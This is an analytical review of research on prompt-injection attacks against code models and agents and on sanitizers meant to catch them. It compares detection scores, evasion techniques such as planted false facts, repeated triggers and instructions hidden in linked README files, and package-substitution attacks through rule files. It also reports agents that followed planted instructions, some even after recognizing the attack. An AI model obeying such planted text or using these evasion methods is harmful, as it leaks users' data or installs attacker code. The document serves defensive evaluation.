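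CoTDeceptor is hard to fit into CodeSentinel's framework. Its disguises can involve statements that the program runs, which CodeSentinel does not normally treat as candidates. Deleting those statements could even help the attacker, because the reviewer might approve the cleaned copy while the harmful code stayed in the repository. A sanitizer therefore has to remove the disguise without removing the evidence that the code is harmful.

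### The families side by side

| Family | Location of the trigger | Statistically odd? | Task attacked | Detection signal it challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEC | Comment | Yes | Code completion | Known phrases, whole-file averages |
| ShadowCode | Mostly comments | Yes | Code completion | Known phrases, whole-file averages, whole-sample features |
| XOXO | Identifiers | No | Writing code | Known phrases, improbable text |
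| ITGen | Identifiers | No | Not specified by Cheng and colleagues | Known phrases, improbable text |
| Flashboom | Added functions | Not necessarily | Code review | Any score that ignores program structure |
| CoTDeceptor | The harmful code itself | Varies | Code review | Any method that needs a separate trigger to remove |

Cheng and colleagues report these node-level F1 scores:

| Family | CodeSentinel | CodeGarrison | DePA | KillBadCode |
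|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEC | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| ShadowCode | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| XOXO | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| ITGen | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Flashboom | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| CoTDeceptor | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.70** | **0.51** | **0.30** |

CodeSentinel does best on the two attack families with improbable text and worst on CoTDeceptor, the only family that Cheng and colleagues do not name as a target of any layer. This may be because CoTDeceptor's trigger is hard to separate from the harmful code, but the paper does not examine the cause.

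Flashboom is the only attack family on which CodeGarrison beats CodeSentinel, even though part of CodeSentinel's layer 1 is designed specifically to catch it. This may be because adding whole functions changes a sample more visibly than altering a name or a short comment. CodeGarrison's training data also included samples with added unused code.

DePA's results are harder to explain. It looks for added lines, so it should do well on INSEC, which inserts a comment, and badly on the two renaming attacks, ITGen and XOXO. It scored 0.61 on INSEC and 0.34 on ITGen, as expected, but 0.56 on XOXO. The share of malicious nodes may differ between attack families, and F1 rises with that share. For example, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.84 when half the nodes are malicious and 0.73 when a fifth are. That 0.11 difference is almost as large as the gap between CodeSentinel's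 scores on INSEC and ITGen. Comparing defences within one family is therefore safer than comparing one defence's scores across families, at least until Cheng and colleagues publish the share of malicious nodes in each family.

### Does the test set fit the claim?

Cheng and colleagues describe their subject as indirect prompt injection in code-generation systems. Their survey of attacks has a single column for code generation and code assistance, and it ticks all six attack families in that column. However, Flashboom and CoTDeceptor attack code review, where the model gives a verdict on the untrusted code rather than using it as context for writing something else.

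Two of the victim models, CodeBERT and GraphBERT, are encoders, which developers usually train to classify code. An attack on such a model makes it mislabel the code. There may be no user instruction to override, so the attack is closer to a traditional adversarial example (an input altered to cause a mistake) than to prompt injection. A sanitizer's success in protecting classifiers is therefore indirect evidence about whether it would protect a model that writes code.

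Of the six attack families, only ShadowCode and XOXO clearly involve outside code that reaches a model while it writes new code. On those two, CodeSentinel averages 0.83 and CodeGarrison 0.67. Counting only the attacks that match the claim increases CodeSentinel's lead, but the evidence then comes from two attacks instead of six.

Many of the attacked samples also had no effect on the commercial models in the study. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 27.11% of samples with Claude-3.5-Haiku, 24.14% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-lite and 18.32% with GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The models might have produced some of these bad outputs even without an attack, as happened in the ShadowCode and CoTDeceptor tests. So for each commercial model, roughly three-quarters or more of the attacked samples contained nothing that met Cheng and colleagues' definition of a trigger. The F1 table does not vary by victim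 model, so it probably counts finding these inert fragments as a success. A separate measurement covers how far CodeSentinel reduces the attacks that do work.

### What does the average represent?

The average of 0.80 estimates CodeSentinel's score on an attack family picked at random from these six. It would also describe performance against real attackers if they used the six families equally often, but nobody has shown that they do. The average leaves out all other kinds of attack.

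Users can weight the attacks according to how they use the model. A company that uses a model only for code completion has no reason to count the review attacks, while a security team that uses one only to audit code may count only those.

| Weighting | CodeSentinel | CodeGarrison | DePA | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six equally | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Without the two review families | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
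| Only the two review families | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Half on Flashboom, the rest shared equally | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Half on CoTDeceptor, the rest shared equally | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

CodeSentinel leads CodeGarrison by 0.15 when the two review families are excluded. On those two alone, CodeGarrison is very slightly ahead, but the paper gives no sample counts or confidence intervals, so the published scores don't show that either defence is better for code review.

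CodeSentinel stays first in most other cases. If the other five families share the remaining weight equally, CodeGarrison overtakes CodeSentinel only once Flashboom's weight reaches about 68% of the total. DePA and KillBadCode stay third and fourth under every weighting in the table.

### Choosing families for a better test

A tester should first check that the attacker could get the trigger into material that the sanitizer examines. Flashboom requires only that someone publish code that a developer later uses. XOXO requires commit rights and a good guess about a colleague's next request. INSEC, as originally tested, requires control of the request. A project that accepts changes from anyone faces different risks than a company whose code comes only from employees. If the tester states the access that each attack needs, readers can ignore the attack families that don't apply to them.

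The attack must also change the victim's behaviour when there is no defence, which testers can't take for granted. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 programs that each contained one vulnerability, then varied the comments without changing the code that runs. Some comments falsely claimed that a security team had already approved the code. Across eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, these comments changed the detection rate by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none was statistically significant.

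Thornton contrasts this with HACKODE, an attack that used comments to make models write insecure code and succeeded 75.92% of the time. The two studies used different models and attacks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the task. Thornton also wrote his comments in advance and did not refine them against any model, and 100 programs are too few to rule out a small effect. But a sanitizer tested on his samples could get a high F1 for removing comments that had barely affected the reviewer. Testers should therefore run each victim on the clean and attacked versions of the same sample and report both rates. If a model's answers vary between runs, they should run each version several times.

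The attack families should work in different ways, because near-copies of one attack can change the average without adding much information. If Cheng and colleagues had included three more attacks with the same scores as INSEC, CodeSentinel would have averaged 0.83 and CodeGarrison 0.71. With three more that had the same scores as Flashboom, CodeSentinel would have averaged 0.79 and CodeGarrison 0.75. The actual set is well balanced, with two families of each kind.

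Tests should pair every attack with benign samples that closely resemble it. If only the adversarial samples contain an extra comment, a detector can score well by flagging every comment, so the benign samples should have a harmless comment of similar length in the same place. For Flashboom, the benign samples should have an added function that doesn't distract the reviewer, and for CoTDeceptor, they should have harmless code with an equally complicated structure.

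Other tests could copy Thornton's controls for comments, which are versions of each program with no comments, neutral comments and accurate comments. The accurate comments warn of the vulnerability, so running CodeSentinel on those versions would show how often its layer 3 removes useful warnings. XOXO could supply similar controls for identifiers with little extra work, because its search often tries dozens or hundreds of renamings before it finds one that causes a bug. Many of the failed renamings should look just as natural as the one that worked.

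## Do the scores carry over to attacks the defence was not tuned on?

CodeSentinel's F1 scores were measured on attacks from the same six families that Cheng and colleagues used to set its thresholds. A user also needs to know how it would perform against an unfamiliar attack. Such an attack might belong to a family that the developers left out of the tuning, or work differently from all of their families. The attacker might also have studied the defence and planned around it. The published evidence on these possibilities varies in strength, and some of it comes from other defences.

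### Keeping the test apart from the tuning

If a tester splits code samples at random, functions from the same project will be in both the tuning set and the test set. A detector can then score well by recognizing patterns specific to that project. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws in Java code, measures this effect by comparing a random split with one that keeps each project in a single set. The model UniXcoder had an F1 of 0.446 on the random split and 0.298 on unseen projects. CodeBERT's F1 fell to zero on unseen projects because it labelled all their code as safe at the default threshold.

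The effect can be larger when a model has to write code. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) reports that exact-match scores for automatic repair fell by 88% to 90% when the training and test data came from different projects. CodeBLEU, a looser measure of similarity, fell by 21% to 30%.

Splitting by repository, as Cheng and colleagues did, guards against this problem. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) keeps each vulnerable function in the same set as its corrected version, and sanitizer tests should do the same with each benign file and its attacked copy.

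A repository split does not test the defence on new kinds of attack, though, because every attack family can still appear in both the tuning and test sets. To test for this, testers use leave-one-out evaluation. They tune the defence on all but one family (or dataset), test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each of the others.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows how much an ordinary split can overstate performance on new datasets. He trained classifiers to recognize malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when whole datasets were held out of training and used for testing. Across four models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

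The classifiers had partly learned to recognize the datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so knowing the source was often enough to label the prompt. This explains only part of the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

CodeSentinel should be less prone to this kind of memorizing because its developers tuned a few thresholds instead of training a classifier on thousands of features. Its performance can still depend on the attacks used to set those thresholds.

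### CodeSentinel with one family left out

Cheng and colleagues removed each family in turn while choosing thresholds, then tested CodeSentinel on that family:

| Family left out | Change in F1 | F1 when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Flashboom | +0.075 | 0.865 |
| INSEC | none | 0.900 |
| ShadowCode | none | 0.850 |
| CoTDeceptor | none | 0.660 |
| XOXO | −0.127 | 0.673 |
| ITGen | −0.140 | 0.630 |
| **Average** | **−0.037** | **0.763** |

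The average fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.763, partly because Flashboom's rise offset some of the losses. The average of the other five fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Both large drops were on attacks that replace identifiers with other natural-looking names. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such changes remain the hardest to detect.

CodeSentinel's average of 0.763 is still above CodeGarrison's 0.70 in the main comparison. But its new scores on the two renaming families are below CodeGarrison's original scores of 0.72 for XOXO and 0.65 for ITGen. Cheng and colleagues did not run the older defences with a family left out, so it is unclear whether CodeSentinel or CodeGarrison would do better on an unfamiliar renaming attack.

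The three unchanged scores suggest that removing those families left the thresholds the same, or so close that the difference had no effect. This is unsurprising for INSEC and ShadowCode, which both insert improbable fragments. When one is missing, the other can still set the threshold for that kind of text. The two renaming families, XOXO and ITGen, are also similar to each other, yet the score for each fell when it was left out, even though the other remained in the tuning data. A stricter test would leave out both, and the scores might then fall further.

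Flashboom's rise is odd if Cheng and colleagues chose the thresholds with the highest average F1 on the validation data, because leaving a family out then can't improve its own validation score. The thresholds chosen without Flashboom would do at least as well on average across the other five families. If they also did better on Flashboom, their average across all six would be higher, and the original search should have found them. The rise must therefore come from differences between the validation and test samples, or from some other way of choosing thresholds. If differences between samples can move a score by 0.075, they may also account for part of the drops on XOXO and ITGen, which are less than twice as large.

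The leave-one-out table gives only F1, so it does not show whether CodeSentinel missed more triggers or raised more false alarms, which a user would respond to differently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors that separates the two better by fixing one threshold at a low false positive rate, then checking whether it still works on a held-out dataset.

### Were the rules written with the missing family in view?

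Cheng and colleagues designed CodeSentinel's layers with five of the six attack families in mind, all but CoTDeceptor, so leaving one of those five out while choosing thresholds does not make it new to the defence. When they left out INSEC, for example, CodeSentinel still had a layer designed to find INSEC's improbable fragments, and only the threshold for that layer came from other attacks.

The experiment shows that the thresholds transfer fairly well between families, but it is weak evidence of how the defence would handle an attack its developers had never heard of. CoTDeceptor comes closest to such an attack, and the defence's F1 on it was 0.66 whether or not the developers used it to choose thresholds. CoTDeceptor is only one family, and it has other features that make it hard to clean up, but 0.66 is probably a better estimate than 0.763 for a new kind of attack.

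Other researchers have used stricter versions of the test. Ghannoum and Ghafari retrained CodeGarrison each time they left out an attack technique. It did poorly on CodeFooler, which shows that a good average can hide a near-total failure on one technique.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) also excludes each attack family in turn from training and validation. It tests AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions, on four families. Average recall on the excluded family was 99.98%, with no false positives. However, the benign prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so only the attacks were unfamiliar. Fomin's results suggest that testers should also exclude whole sources of benign material. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they removed the benign counterparts of the attacks they excluded.

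A simpler test would be to freeze the defence and run it against attacks published later. The developers could not have written rules for those attacks, although a new attack may still resemble an old one.

### Attacks that change the facts instead of the task

All these tests use attacks that had already been collected. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) argues that most collections leave out a large part of the problem. In a typical test, the planted text tells an agent to abandon the user's task and do something else. An attacker can instead let the agent continue with the task but corrupt one decision within it, which Zhang and colleagues call task tampering.

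In one example, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorizes a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a false claim that would justify $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to read that evidence and issue a refund, so neither the subject of the text nor the agent's action looks out of place, and only the amount is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection as planted text that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. The buyer may describe the damage but not set the refund. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false answer would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that information.

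The authority definition differs from the one Cheng and colleagues use, which requires a trigger to cause the malicious output. A failed attempt counts as an attack under the authority definition but contains no trigger under theirs. Applying the authority definition also requires knowing who wrote the text and what that person may decide. The text does not contain this information, and CodeSentinel does not use it.

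The benchmark has 90 cases. In 28, the agent is a company's office assistant, and the attackers are vendors, partners or clients. In 31, it settles marketplace disputes. In the remaining 31, it maintains an open-source repository, and the attackers are outside contributors. They try, for example, to gain access rights, get around an approval, expose confidential data or change what the project deploys.

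In each case, the user's request either determines the correct decision or names a record that does. A language model drafted the cases, and Zhang and colleagues revised them. Two people then checked 111 cases against the definition and agreed on 91.9% of their judgments. After revisions and rejections, 90 cases remained.

Each case keeps the same task, attacker and harmful outcome but varies how the planted text justifies that outcome, in up to six ways. The table shows how each would work in the refund dispute and its average success across five models. The last column is for DRIFT's isolator, a sanitizer that uses a language model to find and remove suspicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools.

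| What the text tries to change | In the refund dispute | Success with no defence | Success with DRIFT's isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | Asks outright for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The decision rule | Cites a policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Expected consequences | Warns of trouble if the refund is smaller | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | Claims that the system can't process less | 19.0% | 3.9% |
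| The meaning of an observation | Claims that the recorded amount leaves something out | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The facts | Claims that the larger amount is already authorized | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The isolator stopped about five in six attacks on the objective that would otherwise have succeeded. It stopped about a third of those that planted false facts and less than a quarter of those that planted false interpretations. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, Zhang and colleagues found that it completely removed the planted text for 78% to 85% of attacks on the objective, but for only 26% to 34% of false interpretations and false facts. False interpretations and false facts read like ordinary data, so they contain little that a detector searching for instructions would flag.

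The gap is unlikely to be an accident of which cases Zhang and colleagues wrote. They resampled the cases to estimate the uncertainty. With the isolator in place, false facts succeeded 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points more often than attacks on the objective, and false interpretations 3.4 to 11.2 points more often. Without a defence, the differences between the six kinds of attack are less certain, and only false decision rules clearly succeeded more often than attacks on the objective.

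An evaluation that tests only the objective will therefore overstate how well this sanitizer works. Suppose a tester tries three attacks on each case and counts the case as broken if any of them works. With the isolator running, three attacks on the objective would break 5.5% of cases on average, while three drawn from the other five types would break 16.7%.

### How the other defences did

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defence configurations on the same cases. They also recorded how often the agent completed the user's task, with and without an attack. The attack success rates below are pooled across all six attack types and attacks that mix several types.

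| Defence | What it does | Attack success, all cases | Attack success, software maintenance | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 23.4% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool output as outside text | 15.6% | 21.8% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 16.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
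| DRIFT's isolator | Removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 8.9% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| Full DRIFT | Also checks tool calls against a plan | 7.0% | 10.5% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against a policy | 15.4% | 25.1% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL | Accepts important values only from trusted fields | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| ARGUS | Allows a change only if the request or normal-looking content supports it | 9.8% | 13.6% | 78.9% | 69.8% |

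DRIFT's isolator had the lowest attack success among the defences that kept task completion above 90%, despite its weakness against false facts. Adding DRIFT's plan did not improve protection and reduced the number of tasks completed. Progent's policies had almost no effect on attack success. The plan and the policies both check whether the agent is using a permitted tool in a permitted way, but a tampered refund uses a permitted tool with the wrong amount. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, full DRIFT and Progent blocked at most 9.7% of the harmful calls that an agent made.

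CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but it prevented the agent from completing most tasks. The small gains in task completion from the first three defences came mainly from one model, Kimi K2.5, which completed only 87.8% of tasks with no defence.

Attacks succeeded more often in software maintenance than in the other two settings. False decision rules succeeded in 31.5% of attempts there, and attacks on the objective in 18.3%. The isolator reduced the success rate of false interpretations only from 19.2% to 15.2%.

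These rates assume that the planted text reaches an agent while it is making the relevant decision. Zhang and colleagues matched each attack with such a task, but a real attacker would have to wait for one. On the other hand, every request in the benchmark tells the agent which source to trust or what to decide, and everyday requests are often less clear. The five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, are also no longer the newest.

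Nobody has run CodeSentinel on this benchmark. The benchmark's software cases involve issues, access rights and deployments as well as code, so CodeSentinel could not parse much of the planted text. Layers 1 and 2 would have trouble detecting a fluent false statement in a source file comment. Layer 3 might detect that the statement changes the answer, but a true statement from a maintainer could change it just as much.

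Some of CodeSentinel's existing tests resemble task tampering, because a misleading variable name is also false evidence. The large drops on XOXO and ITGen fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted evidence is harder to detect than planted commands. But the two studies measure different things on different material, so the similarity is only suggestive.

### Instructions in README files

An attack can also be unfamiliar because of where it appears. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReadSecBench, a set of 500 real README files with planted instructions to send private data elsewhere, written to look like normal setup steps. Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, sent the data in up to 85% of trials. That model is now old, so the figure may not describe current agents.

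Kao and colleagues also asked several language models whether each README was safe. GPT-4o flagged 90% of files with a planted instruction and no benign ones, but only 30% when the instruction was in a linked file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's detection rate fell from 80% to 10%. A conventional injection scanner flagged 30% of files whether or not they contained an attack, so it did not distinguish attacks from benign files.

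Kao and colleagues conclude that no detector was reliable without too many false alarms, but their results for GPT-4o are better than this suggests when the instruction is in the README itself. They used one short prompt for all the models, which they describe as a lower bound, and they do not say how many files each percentage is based on. The clearest lesson from the links is that a sanitizer has to run again each time the agent opens a file, because one that reads only the first file can't remove an instruction from the next.

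### Attackers who know the defence

The defence was not tuned on the attacks described so far, but nobody had designed those attacks to get past it. An adaptive attacker studies how the defence works and changes the attack accordingly. This is a harder test because the attacker can look for the defence's weakest point.

Cheng and colleagues first optimized attacks against DePA. Its F1 fell from 0.504 to 0.230, while CodeSentinel's fell from 0.806 to 0.720 on the same attacks. They take the smaller drop as a sign that CodeSentinel has useful signals beyond predictability. It probably does, but the comparison is uneven because the attacks targeted only DePA, so CodeSentinel's result shows how well those attacks transfer. Its drop of 0.086 may come from its layer 2, which looks for improbable text, as DePA does.

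They then tested three strategies aimed at CodeSentinel itself, all of them directed at layer 3:

| Strategy | Weakness it exploits | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 harmless nodes that seem sensitive to context | Layer 3 can examine only a limited number of nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Repeat the trigger in several places | Layer 3 neutralizes one node at a time | 0.82 | 0.62 |
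| Adjust the surrounding code with a genetic algorithm | Layer 3 skips nodes that don't seem sensitive to context | 0.82 | 0.66 |

All three results are labelled AUROC in the paper's table but F1 in its text, the same problem noted earlier for repeated triggers, and how bad they are depends on which label is right. A detector that ranks nodes at random has an AUROC of 0.5, so if the scores are AUROC, CodeSentinel's advantage over guessing fell from 0.32 to 0.12 when the attacker repeated the trigger. If they are F1, the baseline depends on the share of malicious nodes. With half the nodes malicious, a detector that flagged every node would score 0.67, which is higher than two of the three results. On either reading, CodeSentinel lost much of its ability to tell malicious nodes from benign ones, although Cheng and colleagues write that it "does not collapse".

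The scores also don't distinguish between two kinds of error. When the attacker adds 20 harmless nodes, CodeSentinel might miss the real trigger or wrongly flag some of the added nodes, and either would lower its score. Cheng and colleagues also don't report how often these adapted attacks fooled the victim model, which matters because changing the surrounding code could make a trigger less effective as well as harder to detect.

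Zhang and colleagues found signs of such a trade-off. They had a language model rewrite their task-tampering attacks to evade a separate detector, which saw the planted text but not the user's request. The detector's recall fell from 66.3% to 31.9% on false facts and from 80.9% to 44.3% on false interpretations. But the rewritten attacks did no better against DRIFT's isolator, where the success rate went from 12.2% to 9.8% for false facts and from 9.3% to 6.1% for false interpretations. Either the disguise didn't work on a different detector, or the rewriting made the claims less convincing.

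These rewrites were not aimed at the isolator, so they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who could test against it. The three tests of CodeSentinel are similarly limited, because each targets a single weakness in one layer. Nobody has reported what happens when an attacker combines them or also tries to avoid the first two layers. The surrogate models that Cheng and colleagues used are public, so an attacker with a copy of the sanitizer could try many versions offline and keep one that passes all three layers and still misleads the victim. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

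## Does detecting the injection stop the attack?

A sanitizer can find most of the triggers planted in a test and still leave most of the working attacks in place. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured protection separately from detection, by running victim models on the attacked code before and after CodeSentinel cleaned it.

Suppose 1,000 files each contain one trigger, and 250 of those triggers work against a particular victim model. Sanitizer A removes 800 triggers, including only 50 of the 250 that work. Sanitizer B removes only those 250.

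| | Recall | Working triggers removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 0 of 250 | 25% |
| Sanitizer A | 0.80 | 50 of 250 | 20% |
| Sanitizer B | 0.25 | 250 of 250 | 0% |

The example is extreme, but most of the attacked samples in CodeSentinel's own test also had no effect on the commercial models. A real sanitizer would resemble A if the most effective triggers were also the hardest to detect.

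If a file contains three triggers and any one is enough for the attack to succeed, a sanitizer that catches each trigger 80% of the time would remove all three only 51% of the time, assuming its misses are independent. A sanitizer can also stop an attack by accident. The effect of an INSEC comment depends on its position, so deleting a harmless line nearby might disable it. Attack success would then fall even though the sanitizer had missed the trigger.

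### CodeSentinel's effect on attack success

Cheng and colleagues give these rates for three commercial models:

| Victim model | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 27.11% | 7.72% | 19.39 points | 72% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.32% | 5.81% | 12.51 points | 68% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-lite | 24.14% | 8.28% | 15.86 points | 66% |

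The absolute reduction is the number of bad outputs the sanitizer prevents per 100 attacked files, which depends on how vulnerable the model is without it. GPT-5.1-Codex-mini has the smallest absolute reduction, but its relative reduction is larger than Gemini's. CodeSentinel scores code with a local surrogate, so all three models should have received the same cleaned files. The same detections therefore protected each model to a different degree.

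All three are small models, and Claude-3.5-Haiku dates from 2024, so the results may not hold for the larger models that developers now use in coding agents. Cheng and colleagues do not state how many samples they ran. If they ran 200, the 95% confidence interval around 5.81% would be roughly 3% to 10%.

The CodeSentinel paper reports that attack success fell on open models too, but it shows those results only in a chart, without figures in the text. Another chart compares CodeSentinel with DePA, and the paper describes CodeSentinel's reductions as more consistent across victim models. It doesn't report attack success with CodeGarrison or KillBadCode, so CodeGarrison's lower F1 doesn't establish that it protects users less.

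### Which runs should count?

An attack success rate also depends on which samples the tester includes. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacked samples, and the model handles the clean versions of 800 correctly. On 50 of the other 200, it produces the attacker's output through ordinary error. The attack works on 220 of the 800. After cleaning, 30 of those attacks still work and the 50 ordinary errors remain, so the measured success rate is 3.75% if the tester includes only the 800 samples and 8% if the tester includes all 1,000.

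| Samples counted | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 27.0% | 8.0% | 70% |
| The 800 that the model handles correctly when clean | 27.5% | 3.8% | 86% |
| The 220 on which the attack works undefended | 100% | 13.6% | 86% |

Counting all the samples shows how often a user with an attacked file gets a bad output for any reason. Counting only the 800 excludes the model's ordinary errors. Counting only the 220 best isolates the sanitizer's contribution, because each of those samples contains a working trigger.

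Cheng and colleagues don't say which samples they counted. They can't have counted only attacks that succeed without a defence, because the rates before cleaning would then be 100%. They also don't report how often the models produced the bad output from clean code. In the ShadowCode tests, which used other models, that happened in 8.4% to 15.0% of cases. If the rate was similar here, ordinary errors could account for all the bad output that remained after cleaning, and CodeSentinel would protect better than its table suggests.

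The cleaning could also have caused some of the remaining bad outputs, for example by removing a comment that warned of a flaw. Testers can check for this by publishing each sample's results before and after cleaning.

Selecting only the attacks that work creates a different problem when a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose every attack succeeds half the time. A tester runs each one once, keeps those that succeed, and runs them again through a sanitizer that changes nothing. About half will fail, so a useless sanitizer appears to stop 50% of attacks. The tester can avoid this by selecting attacks in one set of runs, then comparing the system with and without the defence in fresh runs.

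### An attack that replaces a software package

Coding agents take instructions from rule files such as AGENTS.md, which developers often share online. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, planted text in rule files to make agents replace a well-known Python package with one from an attacker. In place of the attacker's packages, they used harmless stand-ins on a private server that worked like the originals but also printed a message when they ran.

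They measured success in two ways, each with its own denominator:

- The import rate counts tasks in which the agent's code imports the attacker's package. It includes only tasks for which the agent imported the right package when there was no attack.
- The run rate counts tasks in which the code also runs and triggers the attacker's package. It includes only tasks for which the agent's code both imported the right package and ran successfully when there was no attack.

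The import rate averaged 79.29% and the run rate 67.68% across five packages and five open models. The two rates have different denominators, so the 11.6-point gap between them is not the share of imports that failed to run. In one setting, the run rate is slightly higher than the import rate, at 16.05% against 15.85%. In another, the import rate is 93.59% but the run rate is only 20.78%, so checking the generated code without running it would greatly overstate the immediate harm.

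The averages come from tasks where the agent writes a program from scratch. On 43 tasks that required changes across an existing project, the import rate was 18.60% and the run rate 16.28%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger amount of surrounding code, which makes the planted text a smaller part of the input. If they are right, a sanitizer that deletes a lot of harmless code but misses the trigger could make an attack stronger.

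They also looked closely at 87 tasks involving the package NumPy, using Anthropic's agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Used the attacker's package without recognizing the attack | 24 |
| Recognized the attack but used the package anyway | 3 |
| Refused because the instruction looked suspicious | 16 |
| Used NumPy without comment | 11 |
| Tried the attacker's package, found it wasn't installed, and went back to NumPy | 33 |

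The three runs in the second row show that an agent can detect an attack and still carry it out. The 33 runs in the last row count as failed attacks, but the agent had already followed the planted instruction when a missing package stopped it. If the package had been installed, the attack might have succeeded in as many as 60 runs, or 69% instead of 31%.

### Detectors on rule files

Wang and colleagues then tested five detectors on 100 benign rule files from public repositories and 100 copies with planted text.

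| Detector | Attacks missed | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard, version 2 | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor, using GPT-5 | 20% | 34% |

PromptArmor raised many false alarms, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the fact that harmless rule files, like injections, consist of instructions to an agent. PIShield, which examines a language model's internal activations, caught only one fewer attack than PromptArmor and raised about a third as many false alarms.

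These results cover detection only, because Wang and colleagues did not run the agents with the detectors in place. If an agent refused to load any flagged file and the missed attacks were as effective as the average one, PromptGuard would reduce the import rate from 79% to roughly 36%, and PIShield would reduce it to roughly 17%. But the paper doesn't compare the effectiveness of detected and missed attacks.

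It also doesn't state how many different planted texts the 100 files contained. If there were only a few, ProtectAI's 100% miss rate would be much weaker evidence than 100 independent failures.

### How the user's request changes the rate

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack's success depends on what the user asks the agent to do. In copies of 20 real repositories, they planted a command that sends private data to an outside server, then gave agents ordinary programming tasks. They put the command in a configuration file when the task was an installation and in a test file otherwise. A simulated server recorded whether the data arrived. The main experiment had 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4.

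| User's request | Attack success | 95% confidence interval | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% | 1.3% |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a difference of up to 4.5-fold, although the highest rate in the table is 5.3 times the lowest. The four rates average 23.5%, but few users divide their requests equally among these tasks. If 70% of a team's requests were for bug fixes and the rest were split equally among the other three tasks, its expected rate would be 14.5%. If 70% were for running tests instead, it would be 36.7%. A sanitizer's absolute benefit also depends on the mix of tasks, because it can prevent at most 8.6 successful attacks per 100 bug fixes but up to 45.5 per 100 test runs.

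The attack success rate depends on the agent software as well as the model. Without added skills or rules, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 22.6% of the time in Codex and 7.7% of the time in OpenCode, another agent.

The experiment also shows detection improving without a clear gain in protection. When Zhu and colleagues added security rules to a set of ordinary skill files, the share of runs in which Codex warned the user rose from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. They explain that the warning often came too late to stop the command.

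An attack can also fail because the agent does less work. In one repository, a detailed request led Codex to use its tools 52 times and run six test commands, which triggered the attack. With a terse request, it used its tools 37 times, ran two test commands and never reached the planted code. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report how often the agent completed the task without the attack succeeding, which was 50.0% for installation tasks and 44.7% for bug fixes. Bug fixing no longer ranks first on this measure. These figures are uncertain because the paper gives two overall task success rates, 64.3% and 36.8%, for what appear to be the same runs.

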